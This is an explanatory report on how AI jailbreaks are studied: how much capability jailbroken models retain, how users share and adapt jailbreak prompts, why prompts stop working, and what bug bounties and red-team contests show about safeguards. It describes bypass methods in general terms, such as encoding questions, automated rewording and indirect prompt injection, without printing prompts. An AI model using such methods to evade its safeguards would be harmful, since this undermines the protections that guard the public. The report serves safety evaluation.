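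Nikolić and colleagues also found that bigger models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken, at least among three sizes of Llama 3.1, but this no longer looks like a general rule. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from Anthropic's bug bounty or expert testers, to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice biology and science questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think at maximum effort. The two studies used different attacks as well as different models. The largest losses in the earlier study came from attacks in which a second AI rewrites the prompt, and Zhu and colleagues tested none of that kind.

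The improvement is partly due to better decoding, since 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the question in some sort of code and stronger models are better at deciphering it. Haiku 4.5 could not decode some of the codes at all, so it failed without attempting the biology.

The absolute loss is the number of percentage points that the jailbreak takes off a model's score, and the relative loss is the share of the original score that those points represent. Averaged over everything, Haiku 4.5 lost 20.4 points and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.1, so both measures favour the stronger model. They can disagree on a single benchmark, as these figures from Zhu and colleagues show:

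| Benchmark and model | No jailbreak | Average with jailbreak | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge, Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 55.1% | 27.1 points | 33.0% |
| Biology knowledge, Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.1 points | 2.3% |
| Cloning problems, Haiku 4.5 | 57.6% | 39.7% | 17.9 points | 31.1% |
| Cloning problems, Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | 97.0% | 73.2% | 23.8 points | 24.5% |

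On the cloning problems, which are about laboratory work with DNA, jailbreaking lowered Opus 4.6's score by more points than Haiku 4.5's, but by a smaller share of the original score. An attacker would care more about how well the jailbroken model still performs. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 got 73.2% right, well above Haiku 4.5's score without a jailbreak. It also beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. A strong model can therefore remain more useful than an unjailbroken weaker model, even when the jailbreak noticeably reduces its performance.

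The table also shows a larger loss on reasoning than on recall. Across all the models, the average relative loss was 12% on the biology knowledge questions, which need hardly any reasoning, and 21.8% on the benchmark that needs the most. Zhu and colleagues suspect that handling the jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning in several steps, but they did not test this. They also used only five benchmarks, which differ in other ways besides the amount of reasoning they need. Longer jailbreaks tended to cause larger losses.

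Multiple-choice questions probably understate how much jailbreaks damage a model's abilities. A model with no knowledge would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Subtracting 25 points from both of Haiku 4.5's biology knowledge scores leaves a drop from 57.2 to 30.1, a loss of 47% instead of 33%. The same correction raises Opus 4.6's loss only from 2.3% to 3.2%. A bigger problem is that picking the right option is easier than writing a procedure from scratch, which is what someone planning harm would want. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 worked on longer tasks as an agent using tools, the average relative loss across nine jailbreaks was 40%.

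The study is also limited because its questions are harmless stand-ins and all of its models come from Anthropic, where the researchers work. Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past the company's current classifiers, so the results describe what would happen after a successful jailbreak, not how likely one is. However, one automated attack evaded the classifiers almost every time and lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only 2% at maximum effort. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. This conclusion is easier to trust because Anthropic would benefit from a large tax.

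Given these findings, what a casual user can infer from a clumsy answer depends on the model. If a small model gives a garbled reply to a long, elaborate jailbreak, the jailbreak may well be to blame, and the reply is weak evidence of what the model knows. With a stronger model, the jailbreak is a less plausible explanation for a poor answer to a simple factual question, but still a reasonable one for a poor attempt at a long piece of work. The user's phrasing may also be at fault. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, and no single way was best more than about a fifth of the time. Hardly anyone experimenting at home is that thorough, so a failed casual attempt will usually make a model look weaker than it is.

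### How much one screenshot should count

This example and its numbers are invented. A woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can design a working attack on a certain type of factory equipment, something no public tool can do. A friend tries one jailbreak, once, and sends her a screenshot in which the model seems to do it. The answer is long, technical and confidently worded. Neither of them knows anything about factory equipment.

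How far she should change her mind depends on how much more likely such a screenshot is if the model has the ability than if it doesn't. Suppose a single try produces a convincing-looking answer 3% of the time if the model has the ability and 2% of the time if it lacks it. Both numbers are low because most tries end in a refusal. They are close because a fluent model can write a plausible plan without being able to design a real one. The screenshot is then 1.5 times as likely if the model has the ability, so by Bayes' rule she multiplies her odds by 1.5. Her odds go from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which raises her probability that the model has the ability from 10% to about 14%.

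If the friend had gotten a refusal instead, her estimate that the model has the ability should have changed even less. A model with the ability gives no convincing answer in 97% of tries, compared with 98% for a model without it, so her estimate would have fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

Now suppose she found the screenshot on social media, 200 people had each tried once, and only successes get posted. The chance that at least one of them gets a convincing answer is 99.8% if the model has the ability and 98.2% if it doesn't. She would almost certainly have seen such a screenshot either way, so it raises her estimate that the model has the ability from 10% to only 10.1%. The image could be identical to the one her friend sent, but the number of failed tries behind it is different.

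An expert then reruns the request and finds that the plan works on real equipment and that weaker models can't produce it. Suppose the result would pass all these checks 60% of the time if the model has the ability and 3% of the time if it doesn't, where the 3% allows for luck and for the model having copied an obscure source. Passing multiplies her odds by 20, which raises her belief to about 77% if she started from her friend's screenshot and 69% if she started from the one on social media.

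The number most worth questioning is the 2%, the chance that a model without the ability would still give a convincing answer. It is high here because she can't tell a good plan from a bad one. If the screenshot had contained a short program that she could safely run herself, and it had worked as described, that chance would have been much lower. One example might then have been enough to persuade her that the model could do the task at least once.

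## How users share jailbreaks and how long they keep working

A screenshot shows other people that a jailbreak may exist, but they can try it only if the user also posts the prompt. Once the prompt is public, others copy it, report whether it worked for them and change the wording when it didn't. Website owners and researchers gather the versions into lists, and when a company releases a new model, people try the listed prompts to see which still work.

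The fullest record of this process comes from ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two open datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. Three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

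### From one post to a family of prompts

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared only one. Another 28 posted them over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific, a Discord account, refined and posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

To trace the copying, Shen and colleagues compared the text of every pair of jailbreaks and linked the pairs that were more than half alike. They then used an algorithm to sort the jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similar prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared in two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

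The earliest large cluster of jailbreaks began with a role-play prompt posted on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants appeared on other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks usually reached websites last, after an average lag of 23 days. From September 2023, however, websites supplied about three-quarters of the jailbreaks, because sites such as FlowGPT let people package a prompt with a model. Visitors could then use a jailbreak without copying anything.

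Users of one cluster of jailbreak prompts, which began on Discord, explicitly asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The cluster took 142 days to reach Reddit.

Jailbreaks also grew longer as people adapted them. They averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), 1.5 times as long as an ordinary prompt, and their length peaked in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. But longer jailbreaks did not clearly work better, since the correlation between length and success was weak and not statistically significant. This fits the "alchemist mindset" that Inie and colleagues described.

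### What the 2023 prompts could do

Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest clusters on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and three small open models. They used GPT-4 to write 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policies then prohibited. They asked each model every question five times with each of the 55 jailbreaks, for a total of 107,250 requests per model.

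An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question instead of refusing or just describing the subject. An AI model graded the responses and agreed with human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400 responses. It was instructed to check only whether the response answered the question, so a fluent but wrong answer could count as a success.

The jailbreaks had an average success rate of 68.5% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak, because some covered prohibited uses that it rarely refused, such as legal advice, financial advice and political campaigning. It answered 96.7% of the campaigning questions without a jailbreak and 89.6% with one. The jailbreaks made far more difference to questions about illegal activity, raising the share it answered from 5.3% to 51.7%.

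Five jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days. This doesn't mean that it worked for 240 days. The 95% applies to versions of the two models from March 2023, while the 240 days is how long people had been passing the text around. Shen and colleagues also tried the jailbreaks on two later versions of GPT-3.5. Success rates barely moved in June but collapsed in November:

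| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | No jailbreak | 11 largest clusters, average | 11 largest clusters, best prompt | Smaller clusters, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

The last column covers 129 jailbreaks that the researchers picked at random from the less popular clusters. In March, these worked almost as well as the popular ones, so popularity was a poor guide to effectiveness. In November, three of them still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

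Both models are now long out of date, and the separate filters available in 2023 blocked few jailbreaks. The best of the three that Shen and colleagues tried, OpenAI's moderation tool, would have lowered the average jailbreak success rate on GPT-3.5 only from 68.5% to 59.4%. The classifiers on Fable 5 are much stronger.

### Why jailbreaks stop working

By November 2023, GPT-3.5 was less likely to answer a forbidden question when an old jailbreak was added than when the question was asked on its own. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request was placed inside one of the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which apparently reacted to the jailbreak rather than the question.

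Such a safeguard is vulnerable to rewording. When the researchers reworded the jailbreaks automatically, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. They usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original. The exact text of a jailbreak therefore seems to stop working sooner than the idea behind it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) similarly argues that individual jailbreaks become less effective as companies update their models and filters, but the underlying vulnerability persists.

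Age alone doesn't weaken a jailbreak. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) found a similar pattern among players who attacked one another's AI systems by prompt injection. If a player changed nothing after a breach, later attacks from the same family still worked 55% of the time. If the player changed their system's defences, the family's success rate against that system fell from 52% to 22%, while its success rate against other players stayed at about 25%.

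The kind of update probably matters too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models, using 91 jailbreak templates among other prompts. Some pairs of models shared a pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, and differed only in the order of their later training examples. In 67% of these pairs, the best template for one model was also the best for the other. The figure was 27% for pairs with separate pretraining runs, even though the data and safety training were the same.

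A new pretraining run affected which jailbreak was best much more than whether the good ones worked. The most effective 10% of prompts on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from another run. These models are tiny by current standards, and a company would normally also improve its safety training when it pretrains a new model.

Jailbreaks posted in 2025 seldom worked on the commercial models available at the time. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 distinct prompts from Discord, Reddit, the code-sharing site GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They altered each prompt in 71 ways and tried the results on nine models. Only 2.0% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

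That is hard to compare with the 2023 figures, because some of the alterations may have ruined prompts that would otherwise have worked. A further 44.9% of the answers were ambiguous or only partly compliant. The researchers designed their system to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but they published results from only one point in time, which don't show how long any of the prompts kept working.

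### Old jailbreaks as a regression test

In software, a regression test reruns known failures on each new version to check that old faults haven't come back. A list of old jailbreaks can be used the same way to test an AI model. Running the list takes few resources, and a developer or customer can try the same attacks on every release.

0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for AI systems, tries its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on new models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 test ended early because Anthropic suspended access to the model in June 2026, so 11 is a minimum.

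The fall from 91 to 11 is large, but the post omits many of the details needed to interpret it. Hall doesn't say how large the catalogue is, how 0DIN decided that a jailbreak had worked, or how many times it tried each one. He also doesn't say whether 0DIN excluded answers that Opus 4.8 wrote after Fable 5's classifiers had blocked a request. 0DIN has a commercial interest in the result, since the same page advertises a scanner that tests models against known attacks. That gives it a reason to stress that some jailbreaks still work, but also makes the praise for Anthropic's progress somewhat more believable.

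Catalogues of old jailbreaks also tend to make new models look safer than they are. Suppose people attack one model and catalogue only the jailbreaks that work, 100 in all. If only 60 of those work on the model's successor, the successor looks safer, but someone attacking it afresh might find 100 others just as quickly.

This effect alone probably doesn't explain the Fable 5 result. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the best prompts lost only about 7% of their success when moved to a separately trained model with the same safety training, whereas the number that worked for 0DIN fell by 88%. Better safeguards more likely explain most of the drop, but they may be better mainly against known attacks. One public set of safety-training data included jailbreaks collected from the internet, and Chang and colleagues had to remove test prompts that also appeared in it. A model trained on a jailbreak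 can pass a test that uses it without being much harder to attack in a new way.

One remedy is to keep the test secret. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, turned known techniques from research papers, practitioners and online communities into a standard test, but did not publish the prompts, partly to keep developers from tuning their models to them. They put 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first plainly and then with jailbreaks. They define the resilience gap as

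share of safe answers without a jailbreak − share of safe answers with one

On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without the jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. Both rates may be too high, because the AI graders tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with the jailbreaks than without them. These models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests, or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks, as GPT-3.5 apparently did in November 2023. A model can therefore give few unsafe answers to old jailbreaks and still be poorly protected against plain requests.

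Secrecy doesn't solve the problem that all the techniques are already known. OpenAI uses more than a fixed list to argue that GPT-6 Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders as well as offline tests. Progress can look different when it is measured with attacks that nobody wrote with an older model in mind. Franco's red-team study tried two kinds of automated attack on three Claude models. The success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5, but 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1.

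Newer models have usually resisted published attacks better than older ones. *JailMeter* (2026) found this when it retested 11 methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. It also found that larger models can be more susceptible to elaborate jailbreaks because they are better at following them.

### What the public record leaves out

People seldom post jailbreaks that failed, so a collection of posts can't show how often an ordinary attempt succeeds. The jailbreaks they do post vary in how reliably they work. Of the 129 less popular jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues sampled, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but about three in five succeeded less than 80% of the time.

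The comments below a posted jailbreak are often the only check on it. Shen and colleagues found users discussing there whether the jailbreak worked. Screenshots are checked even less, because nobody can rerun them. A developer may also dispute a claim that the press has reported, as Anthropic did after Fable 5's launch, according to SecurityWeek.

Popular subjects can crowd out dangerous ones among shared jailbreaks. Two of the last large clusters to appear in 2023, both found only on FlowGPT, consisted of role-play and storytelling prompts, and the most typical prompt in one of them was a request for explicit sexual content. Many people want such prompts, but few want help with a biological weapon, and those who do have good reason not to share their prompts. But shared prompts are often reusable wrappers, to which each user adds a question. Shen and colleagues had to supply their own questions,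 so their success rates don't show what users were asking for.

Gasmi and colleagues rated none of their 198 prompts as high risk and inferred that severe threats are rare in community forums. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their scoring gives potential harm, technical sophistication and popularity equal weight. A simple, dangerous jailbreak that few people had shared would not count as high risk. For example, a prompt that scored the maximum 100 for harm, 30 for sophistication and 10 for popularity would score about 46 overall, below the high-risk threshold of 67.

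Public sources of users' jailbreaks also shut down or stop updating. The website Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, and in December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, one of the forums that Shen and colleagues had used (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Jailbreaks still have an audience. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) describes another jailbreak forum with 37,000 weekly visitors and a popular prompt whose creator rebuilt it for a newer model.

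Jailbreaks that aren't posted publicly may work better than those that are, because public posting makes a jailbreak easier for a developer to find and block. Two of the three prompts that still worked more than 80% of the time after the November 2023 update came from Discord. People need an invitation to join a Discord server, so someone who looked only at public websites could easily have missed these prompts.

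## How bounties and contests turn informal attempts into tests

The organisers of bounties and contests log what participants send, including the failed attempts that people leave out when they post jailbreaks online. They also choose the targets in advance and decide what counts as success. Some participants are hobbyists who would be trying to jailbreak models anyway, but in this setting their failures also provide evidence. The strength of that evidence is harder to judge, and 100,000 failures prove less than one might expect.

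### How Anthropic scored its bounties

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of several bounties that Anthropic ran on its classifiers for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants got access to a guarded model and eight questions about such weapons, and had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight. A trick that depended on the wording of one question would earn little, because it would probably fail on the other seven.

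Anthropic put the same questions to a model without safeguards to decide what a detailed answer looks like. Language models turned its answers into a rubric for each question that lists the key information. A language model then grades a jailbroken answer by counting how many rubric items the answer contains. The answer passes if it contains at least half as many as the unguarded model's answer.

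This baseline catches jailbreaks that produce long but vague answers, which will match few items, and jailbreaks that damage the model's abilities too much. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks, both of which split up the request and disguise the answer, on graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right without either attack, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The last figure is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. An attack like that could get past a classifier and still fail the rubric. But the rubric counts items and does not test whether a procedure would work, so an answer with half the items could pass even if it lacked the most important step.

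An attack that passes on more than five of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak of their latest system, by which they mean that no attack passed on all eight. In a footnote, they define the term more loosely, as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field. Participants did find one high-risk vulnerability in that system, which would arguably be a universal jailbreak under the looser definition.

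The prizes rose with the number of questions answered, to a maximum of between $25,000 and $35,000 depending on the round. In later rounds Anthropic paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, and added a 5% bonus for each further answer with at least three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail. It also replaced four of the eight questions. Participants were given the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on, and this practice improved the submissions.

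Anthropic measured effort in two ways. Participants reported how long each jailbreak took to develop, which is hard to check. The researchers also divided the logs for the latest system into five-minute blocks and estimated a total of 1,736 hours. This estimate probably leaves out time people spent thinking or drafting without sending anything.

Some people also join a bounty for the free access. Anthropic at first gave participants credits to spend on its models, then switched to access that didn't use credits, partly to prevent misuse. Counting participants' ordinary work as failed attacks would make the safeguards look stronger than they are, so the researchers counted queries only from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This filter is sensible but crude, because it would also exclude an attacker skilled enough that the classifiers rarely refused their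 queries.

Cunningham and colleagues report these results for four versions of the safeguards:

| System tested | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Attacks that passed on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
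| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters from the first system to the last, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. Even if the production version were no better than the first system, it would have one or none by chance about 12% of the time, assuming that queries are independent. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and prizes changed. The three newer systems combined give stronger evidence of improvement, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate.

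### Which jailbreaks companies pay for

Companies would pay nothing for most of the jailbreaks people post online. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from the public Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March. For example, it does not pay for getting a model to use rude language or to return information that is easy to find with a search engine. The programme does pay for attacks such as hijacking another person's AI agent, provided that they work at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about its models' reasoning, and ways around account bans. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI can take a specific step to fix them.

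OpenAI pays for serious jailbreaks through private programmes. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required applicants to find a single prompt that got answers to ten biology and chemistry questions, starting from a clean chat. It offered a smaller prize of $10,000 for getting all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five biology questions and offered $25,000 to the first person to get them all answered with one prompt, without setting off moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants describe their experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

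The much larger bounties that OpenAI announced in November 2026 appear to cover only software flaws, not jailbreaks. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT can earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. The article does not mention jailbreaks, and OpenAI linked to the changes from a post about hardening its own systems.

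In spring 2025, Anthropic also offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released, in a bounty run with the bug-bounty company HackerOne (Anthropic, 2025). Participants attacked Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The oldest system in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison guarded the same model, so some of the 13 vulnerabilities may come from this bounty. Participation was by invitation only, which Anthropic said would let it give timely feedback. When the bounty ended in May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or forums, so people can report jailbreaks that someone else invented.

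This kind of permission lets people test questions that could otherwise get their accounts banned. Organisers can also offer models and test environments that a hobbyist doesn't have at home. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without safeguards, with vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. Gray Swan builds simulated environments for its tests, so that a hijacked agent can act freely without reaching a real company's files. A person must supervise each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone it catches ignoring a misbehaving agent.

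### Public contests

Public contests of this sort go back at least to August 2023, when visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas attacked chatbots from several companies. In September 2024, Gray Swan opened its Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that contestants found it fairly easy to jailbreak every company's models in the first competition. They often jailbroke open models from Chinese companies within minutes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took many hours, but clever participants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

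By late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 challenges, 147 tested models, 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. The contests vary in what they test, and several of the largest have focused on agents rather than chatbots that answer forbidden questions.

Gray Swan (2025) held a contest with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, in March and April 2025. The contest tested 22 anonymised models for 44 harmful behaviours. *Agent Red-Teaming* (Croft) reports nearly 2,000 participants. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Gray Swan paid $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempts as prompt injections, so the 3.4% success rate is weak evidence of how often someone could get a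 chatbot to help with a weapon.

In a later contest devoted entirely to hijacking agents, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and broke every model, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. The AI centre at NIST, the US standards agency, helped analyse what appears to be the same contest and presents the results as useful for designing future security tests.

The Arena continued in this direction when it relaunched in October 2026. Its opening contest was Gray Swan's largest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI. The prizes were for indirect prompt injection, where the attack is planted in material that an agent reads, so someone who only knew how to get chatbots to answer forbidden questions would have had to learn a new skill to win one.

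Gray Swan has also kept testing models on a wider range of hazards. Of the 24 models in its November 2026 Hazard Hunt, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. Because both were tested in the same contest, comparing them is more informative than comparing either one with a model from the 2025 event.

### The Fable 5 bounty

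Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic and Gray Swan started a bounty on its cybersecurity safeguards. Only participants in the private part of the bounty attacked Fable 5 itself. Those in the public part attacked Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a slightly different version of the monitor that reads the model's internal activity. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives the public results as part of the testing of Fable 5 without mentioning that they came from attacks on Opus 4.8.

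The tasks included exploiting software flaws, writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if a participant failed, it was probably because of the safeguards and not because the model lacked the ability. The unguarded model's answers served the same purpose in the weapons bounties. Participants could write the system prompt, use extra tools and get help from other AI models, as long as the model being tested did the important intellectual work.

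By 5 June the public part had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes represent roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Two attempts had each succeeded on a single task, and each had to be tailored to that task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones that defenders might also have reason to do. None of the 2,000 submissions to the private part had succeeded.

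Anthropic found the private bounty so hard to win that it continued it with hourly pay to keep people interested. A hard all-or-nothing prize can pay too little on average to hold testers' interest. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours to find and pays $35,000. Someone who succeeds earns $350 an hour, but if only one in ten such efforts succeeds, the average is $35 an hour and the other nine people get nothing. A skilled tester with other offers may reasonably stop after a day. The log will then contain a series of failures, even though nobody made the long effort that might have succeeded.

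### What 100,000 failures prove

If n independent attempts each have the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n.

To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with 100,000 failures, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.00003, or 0.003%

Putting p below 0.003% with 95% confidence means that if the true rate were any higher, a run of 100,000 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same limit. For the 2,000 failed submissions on Fable 5 itself, that limit is 0.15%, which is 50 times higher. For the two successes on single tasks, a slightly different calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.006% on the rate of such successes.

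A success rate of 0.003% still matters if an attacker can automate. Someone who sent 5,000 messages, each with that chance of success, would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once.

The larger problem is that the formula's assumptions don't hold. Dividing 1,000 hours by 100,000 attempts gives 36 seconds per attempt, which is too short to invent a universal jailbreak. Most attempts are small steps in longer efforts, so the number of efforts matters much more. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the four attacks that passed on all eight questions against the previous-generation system took an average of 27 hours each, by the participants' account. The one that did so against the next system took 100 hours.

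Suppose a serious effort takes 30 hours. The public bounty's 1,000 hours would contain about 33 such efforts, and 33 failures only put the success rate below about 9%. If a serious effort takes 100 hours, there were ten, and the limit rises to 26%. The same evidence can therefore be reported as a success rate "below 0.003% per message" or "below 26% per determined attacker", and only the first sounds like near-certainty. Even these per-attacker limits are too low, because many participants will have left after an hour or two, and 50 people who each try for two hours are not equivalent to one person who tries for 100.

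Attempts are also related to each other. If a classifier recognises one way of disguising a request, it will probably recognise the next hundred variations too, so those hundred failures add little evidence beyond the first. Contest participants read the same forums and borrow each other's ideas, which makes their attempts even more alike. The log contains no attempts that use methods nobody thought of.

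Some participants are also far more successful than others. One set of figures on Gray Swan's tracker covers 4,508 participants who sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and succeeded with 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, ever succeeded. If every message had the same chance of success, a person who sent only 50 would have had about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Most people may have given up after a few messages, or they may have kept going but lacked the skill. Either way, an average over all the messages would be a poor guide to what the best participants could do.

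An expert's chance of success can also change from one attempt to the next, which the formula leaves out. A tester who learns which part of a request triggers a block can change that part and try again, so the 500th attempt may be much better than the first.

Cunningham and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the limit can mislead. In the bounty on their two-stage system, none of the 569,000 queries led to an attack that passed on all eight questions. The formula would put the chance of success below about 0.0005% per query. Yet they report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's figures were accurate for its participants but did not predict what others could do with more time and better tools.

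Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions of the Fable 5 bounty similarly limited participants. They could not connect their own software to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks. If the safeguards blocked them, they could not return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message. The private part was short, and its identity checks reduced the number of attempts.

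If a simple phrase or a well-known role-play could unblock help with cyberattacks in general, someone would very likely have found it in the 100,000 attempts. The failed attempts are therefore good evidence that an ordinary user will not find a universal jailbreak by chance in an evening. They are much weaker evidence about a skilled team with a month, and Anthropic does not claim otherwise. It expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

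### Amateurs, experts and automated attackers

Formal qualifications have not always mattered much in these contests. The most successful participant in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson thinks that an undergraduate, even in a non-technical subject, could still become fairly competent without years of experience. But he told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to test the best models, because attacking an agent now involves setting up test environments and planting text where the agent will find it. About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's Discord channel, and Fredrikson says that number would have dropped without a lot of work to keep people engaged. Gray Swan has responded with beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites the best performers to do paid testing.

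Experts got further against Fable 5 than the bounty's participants did, at least on simpler targets. Within a few hours, UK AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agents, and the model sometimes carried out several steps of an attack but could not yet be made to complete long tasks reliably. UK AISI warned against using these times to measure the strength of the safeguards, because its testers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test. The comparison with the bounty is also imperfect, because its participants had to complete a task, and an answer to a single question might not have counted.

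Expertise did not guarantee success either. Anthropic also reports on several outside firms, most of which tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's:

- Trajectory Labs used one strategy to get the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. It also jailbroke several simpler tasks, but about five further days of work on a published technique produced no universal jailbreak.
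- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware with established techniques and failed.
- ALICE found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but could not get the model to complete any of the tasks.

Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried harmful single questions on Fable 5 itself, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. UK AISI developed its own method and got answers to single questions within hours. The two organisations did not use the same questions, but the contrast is consistent with the evidence that publicly shared jailbreaks become less effective over time. It also suggests that an amateur who copies prompts from a forum is testing something different from an expert who writes new ones.

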